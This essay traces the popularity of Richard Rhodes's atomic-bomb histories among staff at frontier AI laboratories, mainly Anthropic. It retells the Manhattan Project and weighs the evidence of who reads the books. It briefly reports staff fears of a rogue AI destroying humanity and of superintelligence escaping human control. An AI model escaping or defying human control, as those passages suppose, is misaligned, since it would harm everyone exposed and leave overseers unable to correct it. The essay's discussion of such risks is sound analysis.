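# Histories of the Atomic Bomb as Reading inside Frontier AI Laboratories

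## The making of the bomb, as Rhodes tells it

Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) is a history of how physicists, and later the United States Army, turned a discovery about the atomic nucleus into the two weapons that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Since 2023, reporters have found people reading it and other histories of the bomb at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These readers see in the histories a situation like their own. They draw different, sometimes contradictory lessons from the same few people and events, most of them from between 1933 and 1949.

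### The book

Rhodes's history runs to 886 pages, or 788 without the notes. It won the 1988 Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction. Its standing among specialists is high for a book by a journalist with no training in physics. Brye Steeves (2020) reports in *Must-read books about Lab history* that Alan Carr, senior historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends it to anyone who plans to read only one book on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bombs.

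Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who helped to start the British bomb effort, reviewed Rhodes's book for The New York Review of Books in 1987. He found the portraits of people he had known accurate, with very few lapses, and wrote of Rhodes's sympathies that "Leo Szilard is his hero." He also caught a number of minor factual errors, which made him trust the book less on matters he could not check himself.

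William Higinbotham estimates in *More Than a History of the Bomb* that almost half of the book covers research done before anyone knew that a uranium atom could split. Physics was a small field then. Rhodes told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Rhodes*, a 2023 podcast interview, that there were only about 1,000 physicists in the world in 1900. Luis Alvarez, who took his doctorate in physics at Berkeley in 1937, used to tell people at parties that his degree was in chemistry, to avoid explaining what physics was.

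### The physics, 1933 to 1941

Rhodes begins with Leo Szilard, a thirty-five-year-old Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, waiting for a traffic light on Southampton Row in London on 12 September 1933. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction as he crossed the street. In the opening chapter, *Moonshine* (reprinted by the bookseller Powell's), Rhodes writes that Szilard's deepest ambition was "somehow to save the world". The title comes from Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the nucleus, who had dismissed talk of useful energy from atoms as moonshine.

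The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified the year before, has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus without being repelled as a proton would be. If an element splits when a neutron hits it and releases two neutrons, those two can split two more nuclei, which release four, and in a large enough lump the process sustains itself. Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, as he says in a recollection reproduced in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*. His first guess, beryllium, was wrong. He took out a patent to keep the idea secret. The scene at the kerb is a fine opening, but it makes the discovery look more solitary than it was. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau saw the same possibility, and Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces Szilard's insight to a wide exchange of ideas across disciplines.

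The right element turned out to be uranium. Enrico Fermi split it in 1934 without realising it. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy, among the products. They wrote to their former colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist of Jewish descent who had escaped to Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had broken in two, and that the pieces weighed less than the original because some of the mass had become energy. They used Niels Bohr's picture of the nucleus as a drop of liquid that could wobble and pull apart. Frisch named the process fission, and in January 1939 Bohr, the Danish physicist whom many of the others regarded as their teacher, carried the news to the United States.

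Fission also released spare neutrons, so Szilard's doubling could begin. Rhodes likes to count it out for interviewers, from one split to two, four, eight and, after eighty generations, the Hiroshima bomb. His arithmetic is right, since eighty doublings turn one nucleus into about 10²⁴, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium, in about a millionth of a second.

There was no secrecy yet, and newspapers around the world ran the story. Rhodes told Patel that Alvarez read it in a barber's chair and ran to his laboratory with his hair half cut, where he reproduced the result with equipment he already had. Within a week, J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at the same university, had a rough drawing of a bomb on his blackboard.

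Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, though the end of the war showed this fear to be groundless. With help from two fellow Hungarian refugees, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, he took the matter to Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's short official history, an economist friend of Roosevelt's told him in October what the letter said, and Roosevelt set up a committee.

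The committee moved slowly, partly because a bomb still looked impractical. Only one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the lighter kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and chemistry cannot separate it from the heavier kind because the two behave alike. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls, by then both in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than everyone had assumed. Their first figure was about a pound. Rhodes puts the real one at about 125 pounds, which an aircraft could still carry easily. They added that the only protection against such a weapon would be to own one and threaten to use it. A British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Its report, together with lobbying by the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, persuaded Washington, which Einstein's letter had failed to do.

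### The Army's project

Roosevelt approved production of a bomb on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, and in June he gave the Army the job of building the plants. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves in charge. Groves was an engineer who had run the construction of the Pentagon, and within two days he had moved to acquire the main production site, in Tennessee. In *Richard Rhodes*, his interview with Joseph Walker, Rhodes explains that Groves ran the whole Manhattan Project, a job people tend to attribute to Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer ran only the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed and built the bombs.

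Most of the money went to making the explosive. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enormous plants separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. At Hanford, Washington, reactors turned the common kind, uranium-238, into plutonium, a new element that can also sustain an explosive chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team ran the first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium under the grandstand of a Chicago sports field, at half a watt. The day before, when nobody had yet shown that a reactor would work, Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the production plant. He and his advisers skipped the pilot stage for the main processes and froze the plans for whole factories while the research was still going on, which later caused repeated breakdowns.

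Gosling reports that the project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* estimates that $2 billion then would be between $30 billion and $50 billion today. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, a workforce comparable to that of the American car industry. Rhodes told Walker that some 600,000 took part in all, including construction workers. Many of them learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

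These figures don't quite fit the book's reputation as a story about physicists. Rhodes gives more pages to experiments than to building factories, whereas Gosling judges the project as much a triumph of engineering as of science. Readers who see themselves in Szilard or Oppenheimer are identifying with a very small part of the workforce.

That small part gathered at Los Alamos from March 1943. Oppenheimer recruited its members himself, going from campus to campus. He could not say what the work was, but according to Rhodes he promised that it would end the war and might end all war. The idea that it might end all war came partly from Bohr, who came to think that a weapon of mass destruction might be too dangerous for any country to use in pursuit of power. Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the project, and he spent much of his energy on the world after the war. He appealed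 to Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to head off an arms race, but failed to persuade them.

Two others at Los Alamos matter to AI readers for what they did next. Teller was already drawn to a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which gets its energy from fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. He later became the best-known scientific advocate of a bigger arsenal. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come with the British team, left before the first bomb was ready to test, and almost nobody followed him.

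### 1945 and the arms race

Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the work continued with Japan as the new target. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another, and its designers were confident enough to leave it untested. Plutonium needed a more delicate method, called implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosive squeezes a sphere of the metal from all sides at once. The scientists tested implosion in the New Mexico desert at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945, under the name Trinity, which Oppenheimer had chosen. The explosion released the energy of about 18,600 tons of TNT. Groves, who had thought the Pentagon impregnable, wrote that he no longer considered it safe from atomic attack.

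A government advisory group, with Oppenheimer and Fermi among its scientific advisers, had already considered demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese first and decided against it. Szilard, who had done much to start the project, petitioned against using the weapon without first giving Japan the chance to accept stated terms. On 6 August an American bomber dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima. Gosling puts the deaths at 70,000 immediately and 140,000 by the end of the year, as more people died of radiation sickness. Three days later the plutonium bomb killed 40,000 people in Nagasaki, and the death toll there had reached 70,000 by January 1946. Japan surrendered on 14 August.

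The American monopoly lasted four years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other agents had been passing information to Moscow. When President Harry Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Joseph Stalin in July 1945, Stalin showed no surprise. A proposal for a world authority to run all dangerous atomic work failed at the United Nations in the winter of 1946 to 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, both countries added hydrogen bombs during the 1950s, and between them they eventually built some 70,000 nuclear weapons. When asked why they built so many, Rhodes told Walker that neither side knew how many were enough. He added that branches of the American military wanted warheads because they brought a larger share of the budget, and that Soviet factories habitually exceeded every quota.

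Rhodes continued the story in three later volumes. *Dark Sun* (1995) covers Soviet espionage, the American argument over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and how the bomb was built. *Arsenals of Folly* (2007) is about the Cold War build-up and the attempts to reverse it, above all the 1986 summit in Reykjavik, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over Reagan's wish to test a missile shield in space, an idea Teller had helped persuade him to adopt. *The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010) covers the years after the Cold War.

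### What a frontier laboratory is

A frontier laboratory is a private company, or part of one, that trains large AI models. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at any given time. The laboratories mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their engineers run a program over enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting billions of numerical settings until the program predicts that material well. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

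Some of the staff believe that this work could prove as consequential as the bomb. Their reasoning starts from scaling laws, the predictable way in which models improve as their makers enlarge them and add data and computing power. If this trend continues, it seems to lead to systems that match people at most intellectual work, including science, weapons design and AI research itself. Whoever owned such systems would have a great advantage over everyone else, and might not be able to control them. Scaling laws describe only how performance rises with size, so the claims about power in the world and loss of control need further argument.

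Patel put much the same comparison to Rhodes in 2023, explaining that AI researchers had recommended the book to him. He said they likened the early discovery that a program could teach itself almost any task to Szilard's idea of the chain reaction, and saw the scaling laws as a rough measure of how far they still had to go. Rhodes had not known that he had such readers. Patel suggested that they must see themselves at about page 400. Gosling's notes place Fermi's first reactor at page 442, so page 400 falls shortly before it, when the physics looked sound but the factories did not yet exist.

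## Who reads these books, and how we know

Most of the evidence that people at frontier laboratories read histories of the atomic bomb concerns one company, Anthropic. Some of it comes from people talking about their own reading, but more comes from reporters describing the tastes of a whole group, usually without saying how many members they asked.

### The reports of 2023

The earliest dated evidence is Patel's interview with Rhodes, from May 2023. It is second-hand, since Patel was passing on what AI researchers had told him. The episode's published description, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Rhodes*, lists the resemblance between AI progress and the Manhattan Project first, ahead of Rhodes's wartime childhood and the odds of a nuclear war over Ukraine or Taiwan. People were therefore making the comparison some weeks before the articles that made it widely known.

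In July 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, wrote in The New York Times about spending time with staff at Anthropic, some of whom compared themselves to Oppenheimer. Roose heard this from the employees directly, so it is good evidence of how they saw their position. It is weaker evidence of what they had read, because anyone can make the comparison without reading a history of the bomb. The comparison also came to mind more easily than usual that month because Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* was about to open. The film draws on a biography by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin rather than a history of the bomb.

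Charlie Warzel's article in The Atlantic, published on 20 July, was about Rhodes's book itself. Warzel called it "a kind of holy text" for the type of AI researcher who thinks the technology might kill everyone. The magazine's summary of the article was broader, saying that "a generation of AI researchers" treated the book like a Bible. Researchers who fear extinction are only one part of the field, though in 2023 they were a much larger part of Anthropic than of most other places where people worked on AI. WIRED's narrower description of the book, also from 2023, as a favourite among Anthropic's employees is easier to believe.

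Anthropic was then small enough for a visitor to form a fair impression of what its staff talked about. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information, that the company had grown from 85 employees at the start of the year to 300. *Machine Gods* (Roose and Newton, 2026), a podcast about the company's early days, describes fewer than 200 people in a cramped office, obsessed with safety and treating business as an afterthought. The staff also had unusually similar backgrounds. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. If a book became popular with some of these people, the rest would soon hear of it.

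The 2023 reports are limited evidence about Anthropic's employees today, because the company has grown. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona 2026) reports that it had 5,300 employees when it went public in November 2026. Even if all 300 people from 2023 had stayed, they would make up less than 6 per cent of that workforce. A 2023 statement about what "Anthropic employees" like to read describes at most those few hundred people.

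### What the Amodeis recommend

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended Rhodes's history on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast in April 2024. Klein ends the podcast by asking each guest to recommend three books. Amodei's other two choices were the *Expanse* science fiction novels by James S. A. Corey and *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's 1962 account of how the First World War began. He described Rhodes's book as a story about scientists who slowly grasped what their work would do to the world.

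Amodei was speaking on the record about his own reading, so we know that one very influential person has read the book. The broadcast cannot explain the book's earlier popularity at his company, which WIRED had already reported, but it may well have added to it. When a chief executive tells a large audience that a book bears on his work, employees who want to understand him have a reason to read it, whatever they think about nuclear history. The claim in later profiles that Amodei is known to recommend Rhodes may be based only on this broadcast.

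His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has separately praised Tuchman. During a conversation at Stanford's business school (transcript in McDowell 2026), a student, Gintare Zukauskaite, asked her to name the best book she had found in the library at Anthropic's office. Amodei said that she had not discovered a new one there but had been reminded of an old favourite, *The Guns of August*, which she had first read around the time she left college. She reread the office library's copy. She valued the book's attention to individual people and to how much of the catastrophe depended on their personalities.

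Tuchman's book covers the first month of the war and the decisions that led to it, made by ministers and generals who had drawn up their plans years earlier and found them very hard to stop. It has almost no scientists in it and no new weapon at its centre. Dario Amodei told Klein that it shows how fast a crisis can move and how little the people inside it understand. But both books tell the story of an enormous event through a small cast, and a reader at a young company run by seven founders may find that way of telling history especially convincing.

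Two recommendations from one family are hardly independent. The more interesting detail in the Stanford conversation is the company's library, which Zukauskaite later described as huge, with fiction as well as technical books. She said she had expected Amodei to catch the reference to it because everyone at Anthropic is so well-read. That is a visitor's compliment, not evidence of how much people there read. But in a company with a large shared library, from which its president borrowed a history of 1914, books can circulate without anyone organising it.

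### The book club's hundred copies

The firmest evidence dates from late 2025, when Anthropic's employee book club invited Rhodes to speak and ordered 100 copies of his book. Rhodes and his wife travelled to downtown San Francisco for the meeting. Cory Weinberg of The Information reported this in August 2026, after visiting Rhodes at his house in West Seattle. Rhodes had not known about this readership until Patel interviewed him in 2023.

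Weinberg's is the only report about staff reading that has a place, an approximate date, a number and a named participant who could describe the event. But he met Rhodes at home and does not describe the event as someone who was there. He also does not give a source for the figure of 100 or say who paid for the books.

The club's order of 100 copies came to about one for every twenty Anthropic employees, based on an estimated headcount for late 2025. Pasricha gives 300 employees for late 2023, and d'Ancona gives 5,300 for November 2026. Steady growth between those dates, at 8 to 9 per cent a month, would put the company at roughly 2,000 people when Rhodes came. Real growth was surely less even, but a headcount of 1,500 would still mean one copy for every fifteen employees, and 3,000 would mean one for every thirty. Using the November 2026 headcount would give about one for every fifty, which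 is misleading because more than half of those people had probably not joined yet.

So the club bought enough copies for something like 5 per cent of the company. That is a lot for a voluntary club and so long a book. Few workplaces could find 100 people willing to take such a book home, and fewer would bring in its author. But the order falls far short of showing that the typical employee had read it, so Weinberg's own figure does not establish his claim that the book "has become essential reading for employees at Anthropic".

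The number of copies ordered could overstate or understate the number of readers. Some of the 100 people may have given up long before the end, and organisers of an author's visit sometimes order extra copies for guests to have signed. But anyone who already owned the book did not need a new copy, and the employees who had made it a favourite in 2023 are the most likely to have owned it. Others would have listened to the audiobook or borrowed a copy from the office library. The late 2025 order may therefore mostly reflect recent hires reading Rhodes for the first time. If so, interest in the book had persisted since 2023, when the company was small, and had reached at least some of the newcomers.

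The invitation also doesn't show that the club's members agreed on what the book means. Rhodes told them he had seen this kind of alarm about new technology many times before, which was probably not what most of them had come to hear. Weinberg also reports that Amodei, whom Rhodes has never met, counts the book among his favourites and identifies with Szilard.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The evidence for the other leading laboratories is much thinner. For OpenAI, it rests mainly on two people, neither of whom was on staff when he published.

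Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, wrote about Rhodes's history before he joined OpenAI. In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (Barak 2023), an essay he posted on his research blog on 16 August, he asked, among other things, whether anyone could have prevented the bomb. He opens by saying he had "heard great things" about the book, which is a small piece of evidence that its reputation had reached a university theorist by word of mouth that summer. He also posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum whose members have discussed the dangers of advanced AI for many years, and nine days later he added a paragraph on secrecy. The essay is excellent evidence of Barak's own reading, but it does not show what people at OpenAI were reading in August 2023, because he did not work there yet.

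Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI, left in the spring of 2024, and that June published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that the American government would take charge of advanced AI in something like a new Manhattan Project. The essay retells parts of the bomb's history, including Szilard's efforts to keep the early research secret, so he had plainly studied the subject. This does not establish whether he studied it at OpenAI or whether any colleagues there joined him.

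Pasricha reports that OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 during 2023. Two readers, one from before his time there and one from after it, cannot represent a workforce of that size. The habit may have started at OpenAI, since Anthropic's seven founders all worked there until the end of 2020 and, after years in the same office, may also have shared books. But this is a guess, as no report places Rhodes's book at OpenAI before the split.

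There is even less evidence for Google DeepMind. No reporter appears to have described its staff reading Rhodes, and none of its leaders is on record with a recommendation like the one Amodei gave Klein. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, has often looked to nuclear institutions for models, and has suggested that AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. But many people interested in arms control say the same, and they need not have got the idea from a history of Los Alamos. Many people at DeepMind have presumably read Rhodes's book, since it is so well known, but there is no sign that they read it together or treat it as a guide.

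Uneven press attention may explain part of the difference between the companies. Reporters went to Anthropic because its staff were known for worrying, and what worried people read interested the reporters' audience. Nobody seems to have asked the same question at Google DeepMind. The safest conclusion is that the habit is well documented at Anthropic and may also exist at other companies, where it hasn't been investigated.

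### Forums, podcasts and the later volumes

Outside the companies, the book spread among people who argue about AI in public. Patel's interview introduced it to listeners who follow technology closely. It spread further on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members write about it more directly than company staff usually do when talking to the press.

On LessWrong, *Notes on Dark Sun* opens by saying that reading Rhodes has been popular for a couple of years, "especially after Situational Awareness". If that is right, interest came in at least two waves, one in the summer of 2023 and another a year later, after Aschenbrenner's essay. The post argues that readers have picked the wrong volume. *Dark Sun*, about the hydrogen bomb, begins when American physicists already have a powerful technology and are scaling it up. The United States is racing a communist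 rival, secrets are leaking from the leading laboratory, and a shortage of computing is holding the work back. To someone writing after 2024, this sounded more like AI than Szilard working alone in 1933 did.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who works on AI governance, meaning the laws and institutions that might control the technology, came to a similar preference for a different reason. In *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, the contributor reports that the first volume has had "lots of attention in AI circles" and suggests that people who build AI would enjoy it because so much of it is about doing science and engineering while thinking about the consequences. The contributor found the last few chapters the most powerful, as scientists and officials begin to work out what the weapon means for world politics, but recommends *Dark Sun* even more strongly to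 anyone concerned with governance.

These posts show that readers want different things from Rhodes. An engineer can recognise the laboratory work in the first half of the book and stop there. Someone who writes policy may care mainly about the years after 1945, which the first volume barely reaches. The statement that "AI researchers read Rhodes" could describe either of them, or someone who bought the book and never finished it.

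The posts are poor evidence about the laboratories, though, because a forum member who says a book is popular is describing his own acquaintances. Those acquaintances overlap with the laboratories' staff. Nolan's account of where Anthropic found its first employees implies that many of them came from the circles that use these forums. The overlap makes the reports of popularity more believable, but it also means they are not independent. A forum post, a recommendation to Patel and an employee's remark to a journalist could all trace back to the same few dozen enthusiasts. The overlap also makes it hard to tell how the book spread. New employees may have brought it from the forums, or staff may have recommended it to friends who then wrote about it. Patel heard of the book from researchers, which fits the second possibility but hardly rules out the first.

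### Grading the evidence

The reports differ most in how close each witness stood to an actual reader.

| Kind of evidence | Where it comes from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Roose among Anthropic's staff, 2023 | Some employees compared themselves to Oppenheimer |
| Named testimony | Barak; Dario Amodei to Klein; Daniela Amodei in McDowell; Rhodes to Weinberg | What particular people read, and that Rhodes addressed the book club |
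| Generalisation about a group | Warzel; WIRED; Weinberg on "essential reading"; *Notes on Dark Sun* | The book has a strong reputation among people who worry about AI |
| Repetition | Later profiles and summaries that restate the articles of 2023 or the Klein interview | Nothing beyond the original report |

No reporter claims to have watched the book club meet or to have counted readers. The best testimony comes from Anthropic's leadership and from Rhodes, who both have some interest in the story. An author naturally enjoys hearing that he matters to a new generation, and a reputation for reading about Hiroshima suits Anthropic's presentation of itself as more careful than its rivals. These interests don't make the testimony false, and many employees could contradict the account of the meeting with Rhodes if it had not happened.

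The generalisations are harder to use. Warzel's phrase about a holy text has been widely repeated because it is vivid, and some later statements that the book became popular with AI researchers in 2023 rest on his article alone, so they are not independent evidence. The phrase also conflates owning a book, admiring it and obeying it, since believers do all three with a holy text. There is good evidence that staff admire Rhodes's book, but the reports of reading give no evidence that they act on what they find in it.

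Nobody appears to have published a survey of what staff at any frontier laboratory read. A useful survey would need to ask when people had read Rhodes as well as whether they had, because the book might have influenced someone who read it at university to work on AI safety later. An employee who took a copy from the club's order in 2025 had already chosen their career, and was reading about the Manhattan Project while working at a company whose own staff compared it to that project.

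## Dread: the history as a warning

Most of the people who build the bomb in Rhodes's history are able and decent, which alarms readers who take the book as a warning. Each had a good reason for the next step. Szilard wanted to keep the chain reaction from Hitler, Frisch and Peierls could see no defence against a bomb except another bomb, and Oppenheimer's recruits believed they would end the war. But every step also moved the weapon further from the control of the people who understood it best. By the summer of 1945 Szilard could do little more than petition, and nobody could withdraw the knowledge.

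The work did not feel sinister to the people doing it, at least at first. Rhodes told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the physicists of the 1930s thought they were doing pure science. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian theorist at Los Alamos, later wrote that physics had once seemed almost a spiritual quest, but that he and his colleagues then found themselves in "the darkest part of our science".

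Someone at a frontier laboratory may enjoy the work, trust their colleagues and have a sound argument for training the next model. Many people at Los Alamos could say the same about building the bomb, so none of this is evidence that the laboratory's project will turn out well.

In WIRED, Haydn Belfield, who studied existential risk at Cambridge, described AI researchers who fear repeating the atomic scientists' mistakes. But if every step was reasonable, as the rest of the argument holds, it is hard to say what the scientists should have done differently, and the warning gives readers little to act on. The most likely mistake was continuing after Germany was no longer a threat, a decision almost everyone at Los Alamos made simply by staying.

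### The mood at Anthropic

*Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (Roose, 2023) describes this fear most fully. Roose spent several weeks at Anthropic as it prepared to release Claude 2. He had thought the company might talk hopefully about tutoring and medical research, but found the staff more interested in scaring him. He wrote that dread was "a dominant theme". One worker routinely had trouble falling asleep because of it, and another told him there was a 20 per cent chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within the next decade. Roose mentioned the popularity of Rhodes's book just after describing how employees compared themselves to Oppenheimer, but he quoted nobody who cited the book as a reason for their fear.

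Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave Roose a different reason. He said many people had arrived sceptical of the long-term dangers and became worried when they saw how quickly the models were improving. Others must have arrived already worried, since Roose also found that many early employees were effective altruists, whose movement had worried about AI for years. Both groups had other reasons to be afraid, and Rhodes's history gave them a precedent for that fear.

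The mood was also less uniform than the article's title suggests. Ben Mann, one of the founders, told Roose he was "not too concerned", and Roose came to think many of the staff shared his view. They worried constantly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, but thought they could solve it. Roose was perhaps likely to hear the darker views, since Anthropic had invited him after he published an account of an unnerving conversation with another company's chatbot.

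Three years later, some staff were saying such things in public. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. He was named, unlike the worker who gave Roose odds over lunch, and he spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

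### What Amodei means by 25 per cent

Dario Amodei's estimate is harder to interpret. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance "that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

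Amodei did not say how badly things could go. When Emily Chang interviewed him for Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), she described the figure as a 10 to 25 per cent chance of "civilizational collapse", and he answered without disputing her wording. Axios later set his 25 per cent beside an estimate of human extinction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Extinction, a collapse that people survive and things going really badly are different outcomes, and one number is unlikely to be right for all three. Amodei gave no calculation in either interview, so the figure is best read as a statement of how worried he is.

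He told Chang that he thinks the danger arises because the recipe for AI is simple, many countries and companies can follow it, and new companies will appear if the existing ones leave a gap. His estimate therefore covers how the whole world handles AI, including his rivals. He compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but still cannot promise that its planes will never crash. When Chang replied that nobody would board a plane with a 25 per cent chance of crashing, he agreed that the figure was too high and said the goal was to bring it down.

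The airline comparison makes the company look slightly better than it should. A plane crash kills the people on board, who chose the airline. In the disaster Amodei has in mind, the victims include everyone who never chose an AI company, so a new company adds to the total danger, however careful it is, unless it makes the others safer or replaces them. Amodei believes Anthropic lowers the overall risk, an argument that belongs with the question of responsibility.

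Amodei's 25 and 75 per cent also add up to 100, which leaves no room for a future that is neither terrible nor wonderful. The history of nuclear weapons has been neither so far. Two cities burned, and there has been no nuclear war since. If AI follows the same course, neither outcome in his forecast will have come true.

Amodei doesn't recommend dread. In Chang's extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that he had looked at how people in history dealt with great pressure, and that "yo-yoing" between not being worried and wanting to panic today was "a hallmark of immature decision making". He said the danger was growing, but that people who make decisions for others should respond to it as a surgeon or a military officer would.

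This is compatible with a grave forecast, since a surgeon can think an operation very risky and still keep a steady hand. It is harder to reconcile with Amodei's dramatic language. In a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on in January, he described "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which would test humanity as a species, and said that people were about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

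### Bad news as company policy

Early in 2026, one of Anthropic's directors suggested that the company emphasize benefits such as new drugs in a charm offensive like those Microsoft and Facebook had run in their boom years. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg and colleagues 2026) reports, citing a person who was present, that Amodei refused. He said that people had done this in the past, and added, "The stakes here are more existential."

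In July the company ran a much gloomier film on television, the 90-second *There's Hope in Hard Questions*. It aired extensively during the World Cup, according to *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) by STALKR, the film's picture researchers. It opens with dark images, including a row of tombstones, while members of the public ask whether they can trust AI and who will hit the brakes. Halfway through, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*, the questions turn hopeful, and people ask about cures and about becoming a better teacher or mother.

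The film is further from the mood of 2023 than its tombstones suggest. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the announcement that came with it, listed the worries the company had heard from the public: lost jobs, devalued creative work, people's ability to think for themselves, and dangerous capabilities in the wrong hands. Extinction was not on the list. The film shows a company willing to dwell on bad news, but mostly on what worries its customers rather than on what kept Roose's worker awake.

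Other industries have done the opposite. Fortune (2026) cites research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because they might remind people of crashes. TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* reports that some viewers found Anthropic's film beautiful and others called it "dystopian marketing slop". The article's title quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has an interest in mocking a rival.

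Many people suspect that the gloom is a sales pitch, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Roose noted in 2023 that Anthropic's obsession with safety had helped its image and given its executives more influence with lawmakers. The exchange with the director counts against the cruder versions of this theory. Amodei was speaking in private, to people who wanted the company to do well, and he turned down the more conventional way of selling it. Some of the investors he was about to court also wanted less alarm, and one fund manager wished he would "stop scaring everyone". A belief can be sincere and also good for business, so the suspicion doesn't settle whether the fear is justified.

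### Rhodes's reply

Rhodes, the book's author, does not share his readers' dread. He told Anthropic's book club that he was watching AI with a sense of déjà vu. He explained to Weinberg, in The Information, that new technologies always set off a moral panic, a general feeling that "this is going to destroy the world". When the British began burning coal in the seventeenth century, preachers called it the devil's excrement, and people later protested against the motor car too. Rhodes thinks each technology has a dark side and a bright side, and that societies slowly surround it with legal, moral and cultural controls until it becomes an ordinary part of life.

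This is a sensible caution against trusting one's own alarm, but it is flawed as a forecast, because if a prophecy of the end of the world had come true, nobody would be left to compile a list of the failed ones.

The examples are also less comforting than they sound. A single coal smog in London killed thousands of people in December 1952, and Parliament did not pass the Clean Air Act until 1956, some three centuries after the sermons. Cars still kill more than a million people a year. The controls did come slowly, as Rhodes says. Slow controls are enough when a society can absorb the damage while it learns, but people who dread AI think society may not have that time.

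Nuclear weapons, the technology Rhodes knows best, fit only part of his account. Societies did adopt treaties and inspections to control them, and no country has used one in war since Nagasaki. Rhodes told Patel in 2023 that the attempt at legal control had had "some success". But he gave the weapons themselves more credit for reducing deaths in war, because countries that have them can no longer risk an all-out war with each other. By his figures, deaths from war and the Holocaust reached 15 million in 1943, and war has killed one or two million people a year since 1945.

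But Rhodes added that this peace depends on "a Damocles sword over our heads", the continuing possibility that the human world will be destroyed. Deterrence works only while the weapons stay as dangerous as ever, unlike brakes and seat belts, which make a car less dangerous. He also worried that countries had recently begun to think their nuclear weapons would let them fight conventional wars safely. Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack may show that the controls work or that everyone has been lucky, and we can't tell which from a single history. The original fear of the bomb was not a moral panic, since Frisch and Peierls were right that no structure could protect people from it.

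Rhodes sounded more worried about AI in 2023 than he did later at the book club. He told Patel that it would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons", that some people were terrified while others put their heads in the sand, and that people had no idea what was coming. This was a first reaction, as he had learned only that day that AI researchers were reading him. It doesn't strictly contradict what he said at the book club, since a technology can transform the world without ending it, and both times he put his hopes in controls. But by then he was comparing AI to coal and cars instead of the bomb, and most of the reassurance comes from that comparison. He is now writing a comic novel in which stupid robots take over a world where only children are left.

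Rhodes's reply also leaves out how the controls come about. Bohr campaigned for an agreement on the bomb because he feared what would happen without one, and after the war many of the physicists campaigned to reduce the arsenals. If alarm usually comes before controls, it may help produce them. Amodei could accept nearly everything Rhodes told the book club and still think it his job to worry.

### Catastrophe and regret

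People at the laboratories often express two distinct fears at once, that AI may be catastrophic and that its makers will regret building it. The employee who gave Roose odds of 20 per cent was estimating the chance of a catastrophe, while Belfield's researchers, who worry about making mistakes, are afraid of regret.

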